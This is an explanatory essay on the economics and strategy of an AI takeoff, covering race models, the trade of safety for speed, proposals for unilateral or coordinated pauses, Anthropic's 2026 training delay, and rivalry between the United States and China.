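Even a leader that had outgrown everyone else would lose its advantage if technology reached its limits and followers could copy all of it. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy and materials in the solar system, it would still have them after every other country had matched its technology.

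If the leader took resources in proportion to its output, its share would stay the same. Its share would rise only if arriving first let it take more than that, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. Forethought compares a race for the solar system's resources with Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when better weapons helped Russia increase its territory fiftyfold. Russia kept most of the land even after its neighbours acquired similar weapons. The same paper lists opportunities on Earth, such as solar farms on the high seas, exclusive rights to sites for power stations, rare minerals, and very broad patents.

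These advantages depend on other countries accepting the leader's claims. A patent gives no protection where courts won't enforce it, and the law on who may own resources in space is unsettled. If clear rules against exclusive claims existed before a takeoff, other countries would have better grounds to stop a seizure while they were still strong enough to do so.

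## How speed changes what rivals do

Companies and governments that expect a takeoff will change their plans before it starts. Those changes affect how fast the takeoff goes, how carefully developers build their systems, and how many developers are still competing at the end.

### A bigger prize and less warning

In *To regulate or not* (2019) and a later version of its model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two developers need *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*. Until then they share the market's ordinary income *b* in each round. If both take safety precautions, they finish together, and each earns

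*b*/2 + *B*/(2*W*)

per round. Let *b* be 1 and *B* be 100. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize provides half of what each developer earns. In a race of ten rounds, it provides 91%. A developer that skips the precautions works faster and takes the whole prize from a careful rival, unless it causes a disaster. The shorter the race, the more this temptation outweighs the income from customers along the way.

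A delay also sets a developer back further when progress is faster. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a developer that stops for six weeks would otherwise have had software 1.17 times as efficient. If it doubles every month, the figure is 2.6 times.

Faster progress gives rivals less time to respond. Suppose a government needs three months to discover that a foreign laboratory has automated its research. By then, the laboratory's software will have improved 1.4-fold if it doubles every six months, or eightfold if it doubles every month. A government that waits for proof may respond too late. This gives it a reason to speed up on suspicion alone, so even a mistaken belief in a fast takeoff could start a race.

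The benefit of being first may be smaller than it looks, though. If every developer soon reaches the same capability ceiling, the lead lasts only months, and racing is worthwhile only if the winner can use that lead to gain something lasting, such as chips or factories.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that the world then avoids disaster equals the winner's *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. Enmity is 1 if the team considers losing as bad as a disaster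 and 0 if it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore lets the leader win if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

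With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Value that second place keeps (1 − *e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 80% |
| Half | 0.4 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |

If capabilities spread, the losing team gets most of the benefits anyway, so it has less reason to gamble and the leader can take more precautions. But spreading capabilities would also shrink the lead. If the lead halves to 0.1 while second place goes from worthless to half as good as first, Δ/*e* is still 0.2 and the chance of disaster is still 80%. Wider access makes this race safer only if it shrinks the gap in value between winning and losing by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead. A fast takeoff could also make the race either safer or more dangerous, since it raises the stakes but may put the leader further ahead.

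The paper's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose abilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Value that second place keeps | Teams know nobody's ability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 0 | 56% | 42% |
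| 80% | 0 | 44% | 19% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own abilities nor their rival's, but that is unrealistic for developers that test their own models every day. Once teams know their own abilities, learning their rival's makes no difference to safety on average if second place is worthless, and improves it if second place has some value. The effect in a particular race depends on the gap between the teams. Two teams that discover they are almost level cut their precautions, while a team that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win.

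Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Publishing capability tests could therefore calm a race with a clear leader but intensify a close one. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of a longer race, summarised in Gan's paper below, secrecy about capabilities makes it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

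People may also react more strongly to their position in a race than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compared the level of risk, players' attitudes to risk, and the state of the race as possible causes of unsafe choices by human players. Being behind drove players to take the unsafe option. If developers behave the same way, the followers in a takeoff could be more dangerous than the leader.

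### Three companies in a takeoff

In a race between companies, unlike in the two-team model, arriving second need not mean losing everything, because customers can switch to a later product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

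Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Under a rule that binds all the companies, a month of delay is acceptable for a reduction of only *r*, because one of them wins the prize whatever the speed. In Gan's baseline, the two thresholds are 8.3% and 0.25%.

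| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, prize is half of what is at stake | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize is a quarter | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

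Spreading capabilities can therefore slow a race or speed it up. If late arrivals keep most of their customers, coming first is worth less and everyone slows down. If more companies build frontier models separately, each has more rivals to beat and worries about a smaller share of the danger, so they speed up. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases would fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read whatever they published.

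The speed of the takeoff also affects how much a delay improves safety. Waiting gives researchers time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. In an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 percentage points through learning and raises it by 2.6 through longer exposure. If the same total danger falls within nine months, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so the net benefit of waiting drops from about 8 points to less than 5. Companies therefore have less reason to slow down in the faster takeoff, when outsiders also have less time to intervene.

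These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and sets *κ* so that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the prize explains less of the difference.

In the model, safety requirements alone also do little to slow AI development. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, which sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. If such audits made every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of the added safety by going faster, raising their research share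 from 50% to 75%.

### The case for and against pausing alone

If followers will soon have the same capability, a leader gains less from racing, but its stopping doesn't prevent others from building the dangerous AI. In Gan's model, one company that cuts its capability research almost to nothing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company. The company's two rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 35%, because they have one fewer serious competitor.

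In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to "unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace.

In November, the argument turned to a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want people at the leading companies to stop building frontier AI whether or not others do, and to warn the public and governments. The writer Scott Alexander opposed it in *Against SURA*. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety.

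Alexander also wants to keep a fallback in case both fail. According to Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies would then build the most powerful AI as early as they could, spend their lead on making it safe, and release it just before a careless rival caught up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason for something similar. Precautions cost money and time, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them, and a pause by the leaders would let the others catch up. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.)

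Buterin replies that this is no different from openly trying to dominate, since in both plans the side that calls itself good races to build something dangerous first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the moral position that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Häggström goes further, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

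The fallback works only if the careful company's lead is long enough for the safety work, but racing for that lead also speeds up its rivals. If capabilities spread within a few months, the company has only those months to do that work. A long lead is most likely if the takeoff stays concentrated, but that lead would also give one company the dominance that Buterin fears.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a less risky kind of unilateral pause. One company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety work and products, and invites others to join. If nobody does, it resumes training. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. But Irving doesn't think a conditional pause is simply easier to ask for, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence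 about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do.

The faster the field moves, the more ground the company loses by waiting for an answer. If it waits two months and its rivals continue, they gain a factor of 1.26 when software doubles every six months and a factor of 4 when it doubles monthly. The company therefore loses least from a conditional pause before a takeoff, when the danger is also least obvious. Some followers would slow down too because they learn from the leader's models, so the leader would lose less to them than these figures imply.

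### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic tried a small form of restraint when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how well they act in line with human values and intentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to other projects, including alignment.

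Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their takeoff model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers have found by then.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research would do more, because it applies to the research itself and recurs with each model. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout a takeoff would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a similar delay, 37 days for superintelligence, using the same group's takeoff model.

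If the training delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it helps rivals very little and isn't evidence of whether a company would accept a pause that lost it the lead. Moving 100 people may set Anthropic back more. Anthropic could also afford to wait more easily than a developer short of money, because it had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion.

Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Amodei instead relies on a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, which Amodei admits also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz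 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

OpenAI's conduct offers some support for both views. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

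By October, Altman was briefing employees on three industry proposals for setting a pace. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would find pacing difficult and that agreement among all the frontier developers would be harder still. OpenAI had matched a practice that reduces a company's lead only slightly. Its promise on evaluators didn't require it to postpone a training run.

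Competition law is a further obstacle, because competitors that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so companies can coordinate. Gan would distinguish agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

### Rivalry between states

A government can order all the companies in its country to slow down, but no authority can order both the United States and China to do so. States may also fear coming second more than companies do, because a company that comes second loses business, while a state may expect to lose its security. This fear corresponds to high enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

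*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes the usual view that this rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would rather race than hold back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people overestimate the benefits of racing and underestimate its risks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

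Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 6, racing alone at 5 (because a rushed victory might end in disaster), a race by both sides at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A fast takeoff makes holding back alone worse. If the value of that outcome falls from 1 to 0, the state needs to be more than 67% confident that its rival will hold back. Trust therefore matters more when AI advances quickly, and it is also harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would hinder American and Chinese cooperation on safety research and encourage secrecy.

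Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from this. Amodei wants democratic governments and companies to control the pace at home, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He therefore thinks the United States should pause first, to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

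They disagree partly about whether a pause would persuade China or merely help it catch up. Even a failed attempt at a pause would use up some of the lead over China, which recent estimates put at four to nine months, though Chinese developers would probably slow down too. A delay of a few months for negotiation might be acceptable now, but in a takeoff that lasted less than a year, most of the progress that the deal was supposed to control could happen during those months.

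The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, postponing superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making developers more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In Gan's model, more companies make the race worse unless a common rule sets their speed, so the order of these steps would matter.

A government might also take control of the leading developer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the American government would begin its own project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. A fast takeoff strengthens this argument, since one company could have militarily important AI before legislators had agreed on any rules. But taking over a company also takes time, because officials would have to secure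 its buildings, check its staff and keep its researchers from leaving. A government that expected a takeoff of a few months would have to act before the takeoff began.

Putting every American developer under one authority would end the race among them. With *N* = 1, the threshold in Gan's model falls to *r*, the same as under a common rule. But a few officials would control the most capable systems. It might not slow the takeoff, because China could see this as the start of a military programme, and the US government would then face a foreign rival while controlling all American chips.

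The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is more valuable when neither has long to decide. But neither government can use it to find out whether the other is secretly training a better model, and an agreement to slow down would depend on knowing that.
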